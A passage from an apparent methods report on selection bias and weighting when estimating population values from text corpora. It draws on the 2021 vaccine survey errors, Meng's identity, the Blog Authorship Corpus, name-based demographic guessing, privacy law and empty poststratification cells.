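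The most direct way to measure the gap between what people post and the attitudes they report is to survey the same people. *Using Administrative Records and Survey Data to Construct Samples of Tweeters* examines samples that link Twitter accounts to voter records or survey answers, and the survey links allow this comparison. A researcher with a few hundred known authors could send each a short questionnaire. The answers would show which values the texts leave out or exaggerate, at least among those who reply.

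## The 2021 vaccine surveys: selection that demographics do not explain

Officials count vaccinations as well as votes, so researchers can also check weighted estimates of vaccination against an official count. In May 2021, two large American surveys overestimated the share of adults who had received a first COVID-19 vaccine dose by 14 and 17 percentage points, although both had weighted their respondents to match the population. A survey of about 1,000 people was off by four points. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, used a formula to trace the errors to who had answered. The same formula applies to a corpus of a few hundred authors.

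### Three surveys and an official count

The largest of the three, Delphi–Facebook, invited random samples of active Facebook users. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse sent texts and emails to randomly chosen households but had contact details for only about 81% of them. The small survey, Axios–Ipsos, questioned members of a standing panel. The polling firm Ipsos recruits the panel by post from a random sample of addresses and gives members without home internet a tablet and a connection.

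| Survey | Responses per wave | Weighted on | Error, mid-May (points) | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 | Age, gender, state, other attributes of Facebook users | 17 | 9 |
| Household Pulse | 75,000 | Age, sex, state, education, race or ethnicity, household size | 14 | 13 |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 | Age, gender, race, education, region, metropolitan status, income, party (in 6 of 11 waves) | 4.2 | 140 |

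The last column gives the size of a random sample that would typically be as far off, assuming for simplicity that half of adults were vaccinated. Unlike Kish's effective sample size, which reflects only the loss of precision from unequal weights, this figure also reflects bias. Using the official vaccination rates, Bradley and colleagues put Delphi–Facebook's effective size below 10 in April and Household Pulse's below 1% of its nominal size by May.

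The official figures, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), were also imperfect, but even if they were wrong by 5%, Delphi–Facebook's error would still have been at least 14 percentage points. Axios–Ipsos's 95% intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves, while Household Pulse's missed it in almost every wave.

### Why education and race were not enough

Delphi–Facebook did not weight on education or race. After weighting, people with no education beyond high school made up 21% of its sample but 39% of adults, and Black people made up 6% of its sample but 12% of adults. Both groups had lower vaccination rates. In Household Pulse, reported uptake in late March ranged from 39% among people with at most a high school education to 67% among those with postgraduate degrees. At those rates, the education skew in Delphi–Facebook's sample would have raised its estimate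 by about three points, while its error that month was 11 points.

Household Pulse was weighted on both education and race, but its estimate was still 14 points too high in May. Unless many respondents misreported their vaccinations, the people who answered must have been vaccinated more often than similar people who did not answer, which violates exchangeability. Bradley and colleagues suspect that political partisanship and rural residence played a part. Both are related to vaccination, but neither survey was weighted on them, and the Census Bureau cannot ask about party.

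Axios–Ipsos's additional weighting variables were not the main reason for its accuracy. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one of its March waves using only age and gender, the estimate rose by one point, to two points too high. The unweighted panel already resembled the population on education. The survey's different question may also have affected the comparison. It asked whether respondents knew anyone who had received the vaccine, and one of the options was "Yes, I have received the vaccine."

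The errors grew from a few points in January to their peak in May, so both large surveys exaggerated the rise in vaccination as well as its level. Bradley and colleagues point out that the errors could grow without any change in who answers surveys. Eligibility rules largely determined who was vaccinated early on, but vaccination later became a choice, which may have been related to people's willingness to answer. A corpus collected in the same way every year could similarly show a false trend in a value if that value became more strongly related to people's willingness to write.

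### Meng's identity

The formula behind this analysis comes from Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*. Like the bias formula that Caughey and colleagues give, it multiplies a correlation by two standard deviations and divides by the average chance of being in the sample. But Meng replaces each person's chance with *R*, which is 1 for everyone in the sample and 0 for everyone else. The average of *R* is *f*, the fraction of the population in the sample, and its standard deviation is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). Therefore

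error = *r* × √((1 − *f*) / *f*) × σ

This is exact for any sample, provided that people's recorded answers are true. The three terms are:

- *r*, the correlation across the whole population between being in the sample and the answer. It is positive if people who would answer yes, or give a higher number, are more likely to be included.
- √((1 − *f*) / *f*), which measures how little of the population the sample covers. It is zero for a complete census, 3 for a tenth of the population, and about 707 for 500 authors out of 250 million adults.
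- σ, the standard deviation of the answers. It is zero if everyone agrees, and for a yes-or-no value it is at most 0.5, when the population is evenly split.

For a corpus of 500 authors and an evenly split value, a five-point error requires a correlation of only

0.05 / (707 × 0.5) = 0.00014.

The correlation is tiny mainly because hardly anyone is in the corpus, and this makes the selection look weaker than it is. Even if every author held the value, the correlation would be only 0.0014. A five-point error means that 275 authors hold the value and 225 do not. With 125 million adults on each side, 2.2 per million of those who hold it became authors, compared with 1.8 per million of the others, so people who hold it were 22% more likely to enter the corpus.

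Random sampling typically keeps *r* to about 1/√*N*, where *N* is the size of the population. For 250 million adults that is 0.00006, which gives the usual standard error of 2.2 points for a sample of 500 people. Without random selection, *r* can be much larger, and it cannot be estimated from the corpus because *R* is 1 for everyone in it.

### How weighting changes the correlation

With weights, *r* becomes the correlation between the answer and *R* times the person's weight, and Kish's effective sample size replaces the number of people. Weighting can therefore shrink the correlation, but it usually increases the middle term.

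In the 500-author example, suppose again that older people without a degree (cell D) hold the value less often than the authors in that cell, so that the true population figure is 47.0%:

| | Correlation | Middle term | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 0.00061 | 707 | 21.6 |
| Poststratified | 0.00007 | 1,378 | 4.8 |

The correlation falls by almost nine-tenths, which easily outweighs the near-doubling of the middle term. Weighting reduces the error only if it shrinks the correlation by a factor greater than the square root of the design effect, which is 1.95 here. If 60% of the authors in every cell held the value, compared with half of the population, weighting would roughly halve the correlation, from 0.00028 to 0.00015, but this would only offset the larger middle term and leave the error unchanged.

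Weights fail in this way when people who write publicly differ from others of the same age and education. Suppose a quarter of the people in cell D are outspoken, and 38% of them hold the value, compared with 14% of the rest. The true figure for the cell is 20%. If outspoken people are nine times as likely as the rest to write, they make up three-quarters of the authors, and 32% of the authors hold the value. To correct that 32%, the researcher would have to measure outspokenness among the authors and also know how common it is in the population.

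*Comments on “Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples”* gives a real example of this problem. Researchers used a nonprobability sample to estimate that about half of people volunteer, with a standard error below one percentage point. The high-quality Current Population Survey put the figure at 24.8%. The researchers had adjusted for demographics, home ownership and medical insurance, but people who volunteer are apparently also more willing to answer surveys. Contributing to a verified corpus is often voluntary too, so estimates of generosity or civic duty from one could easily be too high.

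Weights close to 1 do not show that an estimate is accurate, because filling quotas brings every weight close to 1 even if the authors are unlike the rest of their groups. Delphi–Facebook had a larger error than Household Pulse, although its weights had a much smaller design effect (1.4 to 1.5, compared with 4.4 to 4.8).

Better recruitment can limit this bias. Suppose a researcher invites a random sample of people from cell D to write, and half accept. Even if every outspoken person accepted, they would make up only half the authors, and at most 26% of authors would hold the value instead of 32%. Axios–Ipsos had a response rate of about 50%, but its panel members had already agreed to take surveys. Far fewer people would probably agree to write an essay.

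### What a small corpus costs

A small sample has more random error than a large one, but not necessarily more bias. The table assumes that people who hold an evenly split value are always 22% more likely to enter the sample:

| People in the sample | Bias (points) | Standard error (points) | Typical total error (points) | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 5.5 | 83 |
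| 5,000 | 5.0 | 0.7 | 5.0 | 98 |
| 250,000 | 5.0 | 0.1 | 5.0 | 100 |

Surveying 500 times as many people reduces the typical error by only half a point. No sample with this selection, however large, would be more accurate than a random sample of 100. As with the polls of X users, the extra people would mainly narrow the interval around a wrong figure. Meng calls this the big data paradox. Based on the 2016 election, he calculates that responses from 2.3 million voters could be no more accurate than a random sample of about 400, because Trump's supporters were reluctant to report their preference.

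Surveys in India fit the same pattern. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares the international version of the Facebook survey, which had a median of 25,000 respondents there, with a designed survey of 2,700. Estimates of vaccine uptake had an average error of 37% in the larger survey and 14% in the smaller one.

But a small sample can also be badly biased. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized online polls in the United States, and two missed the official vaccination rate. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* reports a median error of 9.8 points among people aged 18 to 59 across 34 German surveys. Of the 29 surveys with statistically significant errors, 24 overestimated vaccination. But seven of the eight earliest surveys underestimated it, so a researcher who learned the direction of the error early in 2021 could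 have corrected later surveys the wrong way.

A corpus of 500 authors could therefore give a better national estimate than one of 250,000 if its makers spent the money they saved on recruiting reluctant people. It would still be too small to describe many groups separately. Bradley and colleagues acknowledge that 1,000 respondents may be too few to compare all 50 states, but the large surveys were not reliable for this either. In March 2021, their state rankings by vaccination rate had little in common with the official ranking, although they improved by May.

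### Correcting for selection on the answer

The King and Zeng correction adjusts for selection that depends on the answer, but it requires already knowing the national figure for that answer. AP–NORC has used a similar correction since June 2021, weighting its COVID-19 surveys to match the CDC's vaccination figures. This removes the error in the vaccination estimate, but estimates for other questions may still be wrong.

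*Statistical Inference with Nonignorable Non-Probability Survey Samples* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) offers a method that does not need the national answer. It models a person's chance of taking part as depending on both their attributes and their answer. The paper applies the method to a Spanish survey about mood during the pandemic, in which people in a good mood may have been more willing to take part. The method needs a random survey that recorded the same attributes, but not necessarily the answer, and a correct model of how the answer varies with those attributes among participants. An instrumental variable, meaning an attribute that predicts the answer but has no effect of its own on whether people take part, also helps separate the effect of the answer from the effects of the attributes.

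Take two regions with equal populations as the instrument. The North supplies 160 authors, of whom 120 hold a value, and the South supplies 120, of whom 40 hold it. Let people who hold the value enter the corpus at rate *s*₁ and others at rate *s*₀. Dividing each group of authors by its rate gives the number of people it represents, and the two regions must have the same total:

120/*s*₁ + 40/*s*₀ = 40/*s*₁ + 80/*s*₀

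In the solution, *s*₁ is twice *s*₀. Counting each author who holds the value as half a person gives 60% support in the North and 20% in the South, or 40% overall. Poststratifying by region alone would have given 54%.

This result depends on the assumption that region affects writing only through the value. If the North had more authors because the project advertised more there, the 54% could be correct, and readers could not tell from the texts which explanation was true. The estimate is also unstable in small samples. Adding ten authors in the South, in nearly the same proportions, would raise it from 40% to 44%.

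A researcher without a credible instrument can still report how the estimate changes under different assumptions about selection. Bradley and colleagues did this for vaccine hesitancy, which has no official count, by assuming various relationships between the selection bias in hesitancy and the known bias in vaccination. In the 500-author example, the poststratified estimate is 51.8%. If people who hold the value are 1.25 times as likely to write as others in their cell, the population figure is 46.9%, and if they are 0.8 times as likely, it is 56.7%. If they are between half and twice as likely, it could be anywhere from 36.9% to 66.5%, before allowing for chance error. Meng suggests using similar datasets whose errors are known to judge how much selection is plausible. For a corpus, the researcher could ask the authors whether they voted or volunteer, and compare their weighted answers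 with reliable national figures.

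## What must be known about each author

A researcher can weight authors only by attributes that someone has recorded, and often can't find out the missing ones later. Recording everything isn't practical, because each extra question puts off some authors and reveals a little more about the rest. Two studies of opt-in surveys help show which attributes are worth asking about.

### Variables matter more than methods

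Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018), in *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, compared seven ways of weighting more than 30,000 interviews from three commercial online panels. They ran each method twice, once with age, sex, race, education and region, and once with party, ideology, voter registration and evangelical identity added. To measure the bias that remained, they compared the weighted answers with 24 benchmarks from high-quality government surveys:

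| Weighting | Average bias (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 8.4 |
| Raking on demographics | 7.7 |
| Raking on demographics and politics | 6.3 |
| Best method on demographics and politics | 6.0 |

Adding the political variables reduced the bias by 1.4 points on average, while replacing raking with a more complex method reduced it by at most 0.3. Raking was no more accurate with 8,000 interviews than with 2,000. Even the best result left about 70% of the original bias. MRP was not one of the seven methods tested and might have done better, but it too can use only the attributes on record.

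The benefit depended heavily on the topic. Questions about political engagement, such as whether people had voted, had an average bias of 22.3 points before weighting. Demographic weighting removed 2.9 points, and adding the political variables brought the total reduction to 11.7 points.

Weighting made the estimates of personal finances worse. The panel members were better educated than the public but poorer. People with postgraduate degrees were overrepresented by six percentage points, and households with incomes of $100,000 or more were underrepresented by eight. Weighting by education reduced the influence of graduates, which made the sample poorer still. Many writers are also well educated but earn little, so weighting a corpus by education alone could distort estimates of any value that depends on money.

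There were no official figures to check the attitude estimates against, but the Pew Research Center team could see how far the political variables moved each one. The estimated share who supported Barack Obama's health care law fell from 51% to 46%, the share who saw a lot of discrimination against gay people fell from 60% to 57%, and the share who thought immigrants strengthen the country fell from 51% to 50%. The share who thought the economic system unfairly favors powerful interests stayed at 72%. These smaller shifts could mean that the estimates were already about right, or that they needed adjusting on some attribute other than politics.

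### Matching 822 Twitter users to a random sample

Pollard, Robbins and Griswold (2026) report a more encouraging result in *A Demonstration of Propensity-Score Weighting to Adjust a Social Media Nonprobability Sample*. In 2022 they gave the same questionnaire to Twitter users and to a probability sample of Americans, and analyzed 822 responses from the first group and 1,972 from the second. The Twitter users were younger, poorer, more educated and clearly more liberal. After weighting by demographics, technology use, psychological traits and ideology, the two samples agreed on 25 of 27 political attitudes.

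Propensity weighting combines the two samples and models each person's chance of belonging to the Twitter group, given their attributes. People whose attributes are common in the Twitter group but rare in the random sample get small weights. If 80 Twitter users and 40 people in the random sample fit some description, each of the 80 gets a weight of one half, before a final scaling of all the weights. Because the random sample supplies the targets, researchers can weight by attributes that no census measures, such as psychological traits.

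The agreement on 25 attitudes is probably less complete than it sounds. If it means that differences were no longer statistically significant, sizeable gaps could remain. With samples of this size, a four-point gap on an evenly split question might not be significant, and unequal weights would increase the gap needed for significance. Ideology also predicts political attitudes unusually well. The Pew study's benchmarks included harder cases, such as volunteering, which the unweighted panels overestimated by 29 points.

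Everyone in both studies had filled in a questionnaire, whereas a researcher who gathers existing texts has only what the authors happened to disclose.

### An audit of the Blog Authorship Corpus

*The Blog Authorship Corpus* shows how little that can be. It contains 681,288 posts by 19,320 people, which its makers collected from blogger.com in August 2004. The date rules out chatbots, and the collection is far larger than the newer ones that check each contributor. It also has some information about every author:

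| Attribute | What the corpus records | Use for weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Author code | Everyone | Gives each blogger one weight |
| Date | Every post | Fixes the year of the target population |
| Sex | Everyone, as stated by the blogger | Usable |
| Age | Everyone, as stated by the blogger | Usable within three bands |
| Industry | Often unknown | Very limited |
| Star sign | Often unknown | None |
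| Country, education, religion, party | Nothing | None |

Weighting by an attribute of the authors corrects the estimate only if that attribute predicts the values being estimated. Star sign, for example, would be easy to weight by, because roughly a twelfth of people have each sign, but it probably doesn't predict anyone's values.

Argamon, Koppel and colleagues started with 46,947 blogs for *Mining the Blogosphere*. Their final collection has three age bands, 13 to 17, 23 to 27 and 33 to 47. Because a blog can span several years, they removed everyone aged 18 to 22 or 28 to 32 to keep the bands clearly separate. The final collection also lacks the 1,220 bloggers aged 48 or over who were in the initial one. The team then deleted bloggers at random until each band had as many women as men. These steps left 41% of the original blogs.

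These deletions made sense for a study of how language varies with age and sex. For estimating values, however, they removed authors who could have been kept and weighted instead. They also left a distorted age profile. Datamation's *Blog readership surged 58 percent in 2004* reports a Pew survey from late 2004 in which 48% of American bloggers were under 30. In the corpus, 73% of the adults are aged 23 to 27.

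A researcher could still weight the adults in the two older bands. If the target population has the same number of people at every age, a quarter of it falls in the 23-to-27 band and three-quarters in the 33-to-47 band. Bloggers in the first band then get a weight of 0.34 and those in the second get 2.8. The effective sample size is about 5,100, more than enough for a precise estimate.

But it isn't clear which population the estimate would describe. The corpus does not record where anyone lived, so the researcher cannot choose a census to match. The weights cannot adjust for education, and the weighted average does not cover people over 47. The older bloggers, who get the larger weights, may also be unusual for their age. Argamon and colleagues note that these bloggers might have been early adopters of technology.

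Older bloggers used words about religion, politics and family more often, so an unweighted reading would understate how often adults of the time wrote about these subjects. Weighting by age would help correct this, but only within the ages covered.

In *SlopBench*, Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026) used 60,000 posts from these blogs as a human standard for judging stock phrases in essays by 18 language models. They are careful to claim that they measure only distance from a "human domain reference", not from human writing in general. They also warn that their reference collections are all in English and provide historical rates, and that norms of style vary between cultures. An estimate of values from the same posts would need a similarly narrow label, perhaps "people who blogged in English in 2004 and gave their age and sex".

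### A minimum record

The gaps in the blog corpus suggest what a researcher should record for every author from the start:

| Item | Why the weights need it | How to record it |
|---|---|---|
| Author identifier | To give each author one weight, however much they wrote | One code on all of a person's texts |
| Country | To choose the target population | Where the author lived at the time of writing |
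| Date | To match the population of the right year | The date of each text |
| Age | To build the cells | Year of birth |
| Sex | To build the cells | The census question and its categories |
| Education | To build the cells | Highest qualification, in the census categories |
| Attributes tied to the value | To make authors comparable with others in their cell | The exact wording of a reference survey |

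The right-hand column matters as much as the others because the population share and the corpus share in a weight must refer to the same group. The blog corpus's 23-to-27 age band can't be matched to a census table with bands of 20 to 24 and 25 to 29, whereas a year of birth would work with any table. Education is easier to get wrong. If the author form records whether people went to university but the census records whether they have a degree, those who dropped out count as graduates in the corpus and as non-graduates in the population.

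The last row of the table depends on the research question. Religion would be an obvious choice for a study of duties to family, and party for one of attitudes to welfare. In the 500-author example, eight of the 25 older authors without a degree (cell D) express the value. Suppose that ten of the 25 go to church and five of those ten express it, compared with three of the other 15. If 70% of all older people without a degree go to church, the figure for the cell should be

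0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 20 = 41%

instead of 32%, and the population estimate rises from 51.8% to 55.4%. Without knowing which ten authors go to church, the researcher could not make this correction. It also costs precision, since each of the ten now has a weight of 14.

The 70% figure needs a source. Some censuses record religion, including the one in England and Wales, but Mercer, Lau and Kennedy point out that no US government survey measures party, ideology or religious affiliation. They took those figures from other surveys, such as the General Social Survey. Some of their methods also needed a file of individuals with every attribute filled in, so they used a statistical model to give each person in a large census survey a plausible party, ideology and religion, based on the attributes the surveys shared.

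Weighting targets such as party shares can go out of date. Party loyalties shift, and if a researcher keeps weighting to old shares, real changes in opinion can disappear from the results. Church attendance would pose the same problem for someone tracking values over several years. Targets for age and sex are safer because censuses and official estimates keep them current.

### Asking authors, linking records and guessing

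The best way to fill in the record is to ask the authors. The makers of the Spoken BNC2014 did this and withheld payment until every form was complete. If answering is optional, the authors who answer may differ from those who don't. *The Wikipedia Gender Gap Revisited* examines a voluntary survey of Wikipedia's readers and editors. To estimate the bias, the study compared the readers who responded with readers in a nationally representative phone survey, and used propensity scores to adjust for the difference. A researcher would need a similar outside standard to correct a corpus in which half the authors had left the form blank.

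Linking authors to existing records avoids the form but also loses people. Barberá, for example, required a unique match in the voter registers, which tends to exclude people with common names. Linking with consent loses people who don't give a valid account name. In one Pew Research Center study, 76% of confirmed Twitter users gave one.

If neither is possible, researchers often guess from names. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, tested this on 19,998 voters in North Carolina, where the voter file records self-reported race. The best traditional tool was right for 78.5% of voters in the four main groups. A tool that used surnames alone was right for 63.5%, but it labelled 82% of Black voters as white. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from 2025, labelled only half of the voters. It was right for 89% of those, slightly less than the best traditional tool achieved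 on the same voters.

Errors at these rates badly distort comparisons between groups. In the sample, 73% of Black voters and 20% of white voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 53 points. When Pipal and colleagues treated each tool's most likely label as correct, the measured gap shrank to between 18 and 34 points, because each labelled group contained many people from other groups.

Missing labels caused a separate bias. Haiku answered "Unknown" more often for older Black voters, so the Black voters it did label were younger on average than Black voters overall. According to its labels, white voters were on average 10.3 years older than Black voters, but the real gap was 4.3 years.

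Names predict gender more accurately for some groups than for others. Every tool was right about the gender of at least 97% of the political scientists it labelled. But for a sample of 10,000 Chinese names in Latin letters, which deliberately included many ambiguous ones, even the best possible tool would have been wrong for a fifth of the people, because men and women share many of these names.

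Education is harder still to guess, as the models for Twitter users showed. Suppose that software gets it right for 80% of the authors in each cell of the 500-author example, and that its mistakes have nothing to do with the value:

| Cell, as labelled | Authors with this label | Correctly labelled | Express the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: young, degree | 215 | 200 | 78.6% |
| B: young, no degree | 110 | 60 | 69.1% |
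| C: older, degree | 125 | 120 | 58.9% |
| D: older, no degree | 50 | 20 | 48.8% |

With a fifth of the authors mislabeled, the poststratified estimate is 60.4%, compared with 51.8% with correct labels and 68.6% without weights, so the wrong labels undo half of the correction. Most of the error comes from cell D, where 30 of the 50 authors are actually graduates. Graduates outnumber non-graduates six to one among the older authors, so mislabeling even a modest share of them leaves more graduates than non-graduates in that cell.

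The largest weight falls from 8 to 4, and the effective sample size rises from 132 to about 240. A researcher who looked only at these figures would wrongly think that the corpus had improved.

A method called BIRDiE reduced the problem for party registration, coming within three points of the true gap. It starts from each person's probability of belonging to each racial group, then estimates race and the outcome together. It assumes that names are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same place. Pipal and colleagues know of no validated equivalent for gender or for names outside the United States.

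Another solution is to measure the population with the same error-prone method as the corpus. Robbins, one of the researchers on the study of 822 Twitter users, describes how the team extended it to tens of thousands of users who had not taken the survey. They used the survey answers to build proxies for people's attributes from more than 100,000 features of their profiles and tweets. They then weighted the surveyed users to match the public and averaged each proxy. They used these averages, rather than census figures, as the targets for weighting the larger group.

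The advantage is that errors in the proxies affect both sides of the comparison. If the proxy for age is ten years too low for everyone, so is the target. The county studies lacked this protection because they compared guessed ages with real ones from the census. Robbins reports that the resulting measure of political approval followed the polls, but reacted more strongly to events such as debates.

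Researchers could send a questionnaire to a few hundred authors and extend the results to the rest. This works only if the surveyed authors resemble the others once the measured attributes are accounted for. Proxies built from the texts may also reflect the value being estimated, so features from author profiles would be safer.

### Privacy law and sensitive attributes

The attributes that best predict values are often those the law protects most. Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing data that reveal a person's ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, health or sexual orientation, among other things. Michael and Kostekoglou (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus*, note that it allows ten exceptions. These include explicit consent and scientific or statistical research with safeguards in law. Article 9 does not cover age,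 sex or education, but it may cover the value under study, since a belief about what people owe their families could count as philosophical.

The authors' consent is therefore the simplest basis for the record. Guessing an author's religion from a name or an essay is riskier, because the prohibition covers data that reveal a belief the author never stated.

An amendment to the EU's AI Act, in force since 27 July 2026, gives developers a wider legal basis for using sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and reduce bias, as IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* explains. This might cover a company that weights training texts by their authors' religion. It is less likely to help someone who only wants to estimate what a population values, because they have no AI system to correct.

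The safeguards could also make reweighting harder. Arnold & Porter's *EU Digital Omnibus* reports that the change, as the European Commission first proposed it, required users to show that no other data would do and to delete the sensitive data once they had dealt with the bias. A researcher who had deleted the data on authors' religion could not recalculate the weights when a new census appeared.

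A separate reform of the GDPR is still under negotiation. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states want to keep the current definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).

### Small cells and recognizable authors

Replacing names with codes does not protect an author whose combination of attributes is unusual. Five age bands, two sexes and three levels of education make 30 combinations. If each of 500 authors is equally likely to have any of them, practically nobody is alone in one. Adding ten regions makes 300 combinations, and 19% of the authors are alone. Adding six religious categories makes 1,800, and 76% are alone. Anyone who knew that a neighbor had contributed, and knew the neighbor's age, sex, education and region, could often find that person's religion and everything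 they had written in the corpus.

Real authors are spread unevenly across the cells. Most share a cell with many others, and those who are alone in a cell tend to come from groups that are underrepresented in the corpus. These lone authors have the highest weights and are the easiest to recognize, and they are also the people a project most needs to avoid frightening away.

The texts can also identify people. A blog post may mention a street, an employer or a sister's wedding, and anyone can search for a distinctive sentence online. Removing such details protects the author but can remove evidence of what the author values.

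One precaution is to keep the attributes from the people who read the texts. *The US COVID-19 Trends and Impact Survey* describes how the Delphi–Facebook survey did this. Facebook gave each invited user a random code, and Carnegie Mellon University collected the answers. The university sent Facebook the codes of those who had finished, and Facebook calculated their weights from its own data. The researchers received a weight for each person but could not use it to identify anyone's account.

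A writers' union could do the same for its members. But in a small corpus, an author's weight may reveal their attributes. In the 500-author example, each cell has its own weight, so anyone who sees an author with a weight of 8 knows that the author is older and has no degree. The union could avoid this by calculating the weighted averages itself and publishing only those.

This arrangement also leaves the researcher dependent on what the other organization knows. A researcher who has only the weights cannot later add a missing attribute, such as education or race, both of which Facebook's weights left out.

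### Authors who agree to be identified

Checking that a person wrote a text often means finding out who the person is. Some authors would refuse to give up their privacy by signing a declaration, sitting through an interview or letting software record their typing, so a corpus that requires such checks leaves them out. The blog corpus is less selective, though Argamon and colleagues collected only blogs whose authors had stated both their age and their sex.

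This kind of selection can bias estimates of the values under study. Suppose a project asks people to prove their identity and 76% agree, which is the share who gave Pew their account names. Suppose also that half of those asked consider privacy very important, and that 60% of this half agree, compared with 92% of the others. Then only 39% of the verified authors consider privacy very important. Weighting by age, sex and education would not bring this figure back to 50% if the two groups were otherwise alike.

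People who value privacy may refuse to be verified, as may those who distrust institutions or could lose a job or a friendship over their opinions. A corpus of verified authors could therefore make a population look more trusting and conventional than it is.

A researcher can measure part of this effect by having all volunteers answer a short anonymous questionnaire about their background and values before they hear about the identity check. The researcher can then compare those who refuse the check with those who accept it, and weight the verified authors to match all the volunteers. This separates the effect of the check from the effect of the invitation, but it doesn't correct for people who never volunteered.

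Projects could also verify some texts without identifying anyone, for example by running anonymous essays through a detector and asking each author for the minimum record without a name. They would have to accept that some people might lie about their age or submit several essays under different codes. A project could collect part of the corpus this way and part with full identification, then compare the two groups. If they expressed a value at very different rates within the same cells, the identity check, or the lack of one, would be affecting the estimate.

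## Groups with no authors: why weights cannot restore them

A poststratification weight divides a cell's share of the population by its share of the authors, so it is undefined for a cell with no authors. A weight of 8 can make 25 authors count as 200, but weighting requires at least one author in the cell.

Suppose the 500-author example had no older authors without a degree (cell D). The other 475 authors represent only 60% of the population. Weighting them to match that 60% gives

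(0.15 × 80 + 0.25 × 60 + 0.20 × 60) / 0.60 = 65%

instead of the 51.8% that all four cells give. Raking can often work around a missing cell, but not this one. Older people are 60% of the population, and all the remaining older authors have degrees. To match the age totals, older graduates would have to make up 60% of the weighted authors, yet graduates of all ages are only 35% of the population. The weights would swing between the two targets and never settle.

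### How large the bias can be

Chen, Li and Wu (2023), in *Dealing with undercoverage for non-probability survey samples*, give a simple formula for the error that a missing group causes:

bias = *W*m × (*ȳ*c − *ȳ*m)

*W*m is the missing people's share of the population, *ȳ*c is the average among the people the sample covers, and *ȳ*m is the average among those it misses. For cell D the bias is 0.40 × (65 − 32) = 13.2 points. Recruiting more authors from the other three cells would not reduce this bias, because the missing group's share of the population and its difference from the rest would stay the same. Leaving out a group that makes up only 1% of the population cannot bias the estimate by more than one point.

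The census supplies *W*m, but the corpus has no data for estimating *ȳ*m. The 32% in this calculation comes from the 25 authors whom the example removed. Without them, support in cell D could be anywhere from zero to 100%, so support in the population could be between 39% and 79%. The width of this range equals cell D's share of the population, 40 points, however many authors the other cells have. Chance error in the other cells widens the range to roughly 36% to 82%.

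Wu (2022), in *Author's response to comments on "Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples"*, shows that bias among the people a sample covers can partly cancel the bias from those it misses. If the authors in the other three cells understated support by five points, the estimate would be 60%, only 8.2 points too high. Improving the weights within those cells would then make the population estimate worse.

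### Empty cells and absent groups

Empty cells are normal when researchers weight on several attributes at once. In *Bayesian hierarchical weighting adjustment and survey inference* (2017), a survey of 2,002 people leaves most cells empty or sparse. *Unit Level Modeling of Survey Data for Small Area Estimation* (2019) explains that multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) can still produce estimates for empty cells.

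Cell D is empty in this sense. The corpus has older authors and authors without a degree, but none who are both. A model can estimate the effect of age from the graduates and the effect of education from the younger authors, which gives the 36% calculated earlier for cell D. The population estimate is then 39 + 0.40 × 36 = 53.4%, only 1.6 points too high.

The estimate is accurate because age and education happen to combine in the example much as the model assumes. If only 15% of cell D held the value, as in the earlier case of a wrong model, the true population figure would be 45.0%, but the model would still give 53.4%.

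If we also remove the older graduates, all 325 remaining authors are young, so nobody can estimate the effect of age from this corpus. *Improving multilevel regression and poststratification with structured priors* (2019) describes how group effects pull each cell towards an overall regression, with the strongest pull on sparse cells. A group with no authors has no texts to counter this pull, so the model returns its prior, meaning what the researcher assumed about the group before seeing any data.

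The usual prior centers each group effect on zero. Older people therefore get the same estimates as young people with the same education, 80% for graduates and 60% for the rest, and the population estimate is 67%. How uncertain that estimate looks depends on how much the researcher allowed the two age groups to differ:

| Assumed odds of holding the value among older people | Support in the population |
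|---|---|
| Same as among young people with the same education | 67% |
| Within a factor of two of theirs | 57 to 75% |
| Within a factor of seven | 41 to 83% |
| Anything | 27 to 87% |

Even a factor of two gives a range that misses the true figure of 51.8%. The researcher could not have discovered this from the young authors' texts.

Some missing groups fall between groups that do have authors. In the blog corpus, a model could estimate what people aged 28 to 32 value from the age groups on either side, but for people over 47 it would have to extend a trend past the oldest authors in the data.

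An absent group is hardest to notice when nobody has recorded the attribute that defines it. Cell D could contain 25 authors, all of whom can read. Weighting would then use literate older people to represent illiterate ones, and a table of authors by age and education would not show the gap.

### Why prediction does not avoid the problem

A prediction model never divides by a cell's share of the authors, so it may seem not to need authors of every kind. Wu explains why it does. Such a model relies on exchangeability:

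average of *y* given *x* and being in the sample = average of *y* given *x*

Here *x* stands for a person's attributes and *y* for the value. If nobody with attributes *x* could enter the sample, the left-hand side is an average over no one. The model can still produce a number for these people, but only by assuming that they follow a pattern found among others. Zhang (2018), in *On valid descriptive inference from non-probability sample*, says that extending a pattern this way rests on subjective belief rather than empirical evidence.

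*Data integration of non-probability and probability samples with deterministic predictive mean matching* (Czerniawska, Chlebicki and colleagues, 2024) offers a partial counterexample. Its method fits a regression to the volunteers and uses it to predict an answer for every person in a separate random sample. Each of those people is then given the real answer of the volunteer whose predicted answer is closest to their own. The method doesn't require everyone to have had a chance of volunteering, and in simulations it mostly worked well even when some people had none.

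It requires a sound regression in place of positivity, and the standard version also assumes that a large enough sample contains volunteers with attributes similar to those of each person in the random sample. Cell D shows what happens when there are no such volunteers. The model predicts 36% for its members, but the closest authors are young people without a degree and older graduates, both at 60%. Copying their answers puts cell D at 60% and the population at 63%. Merging cell D with either of those cells would give the same result.

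### Missed by chance or unable to enter

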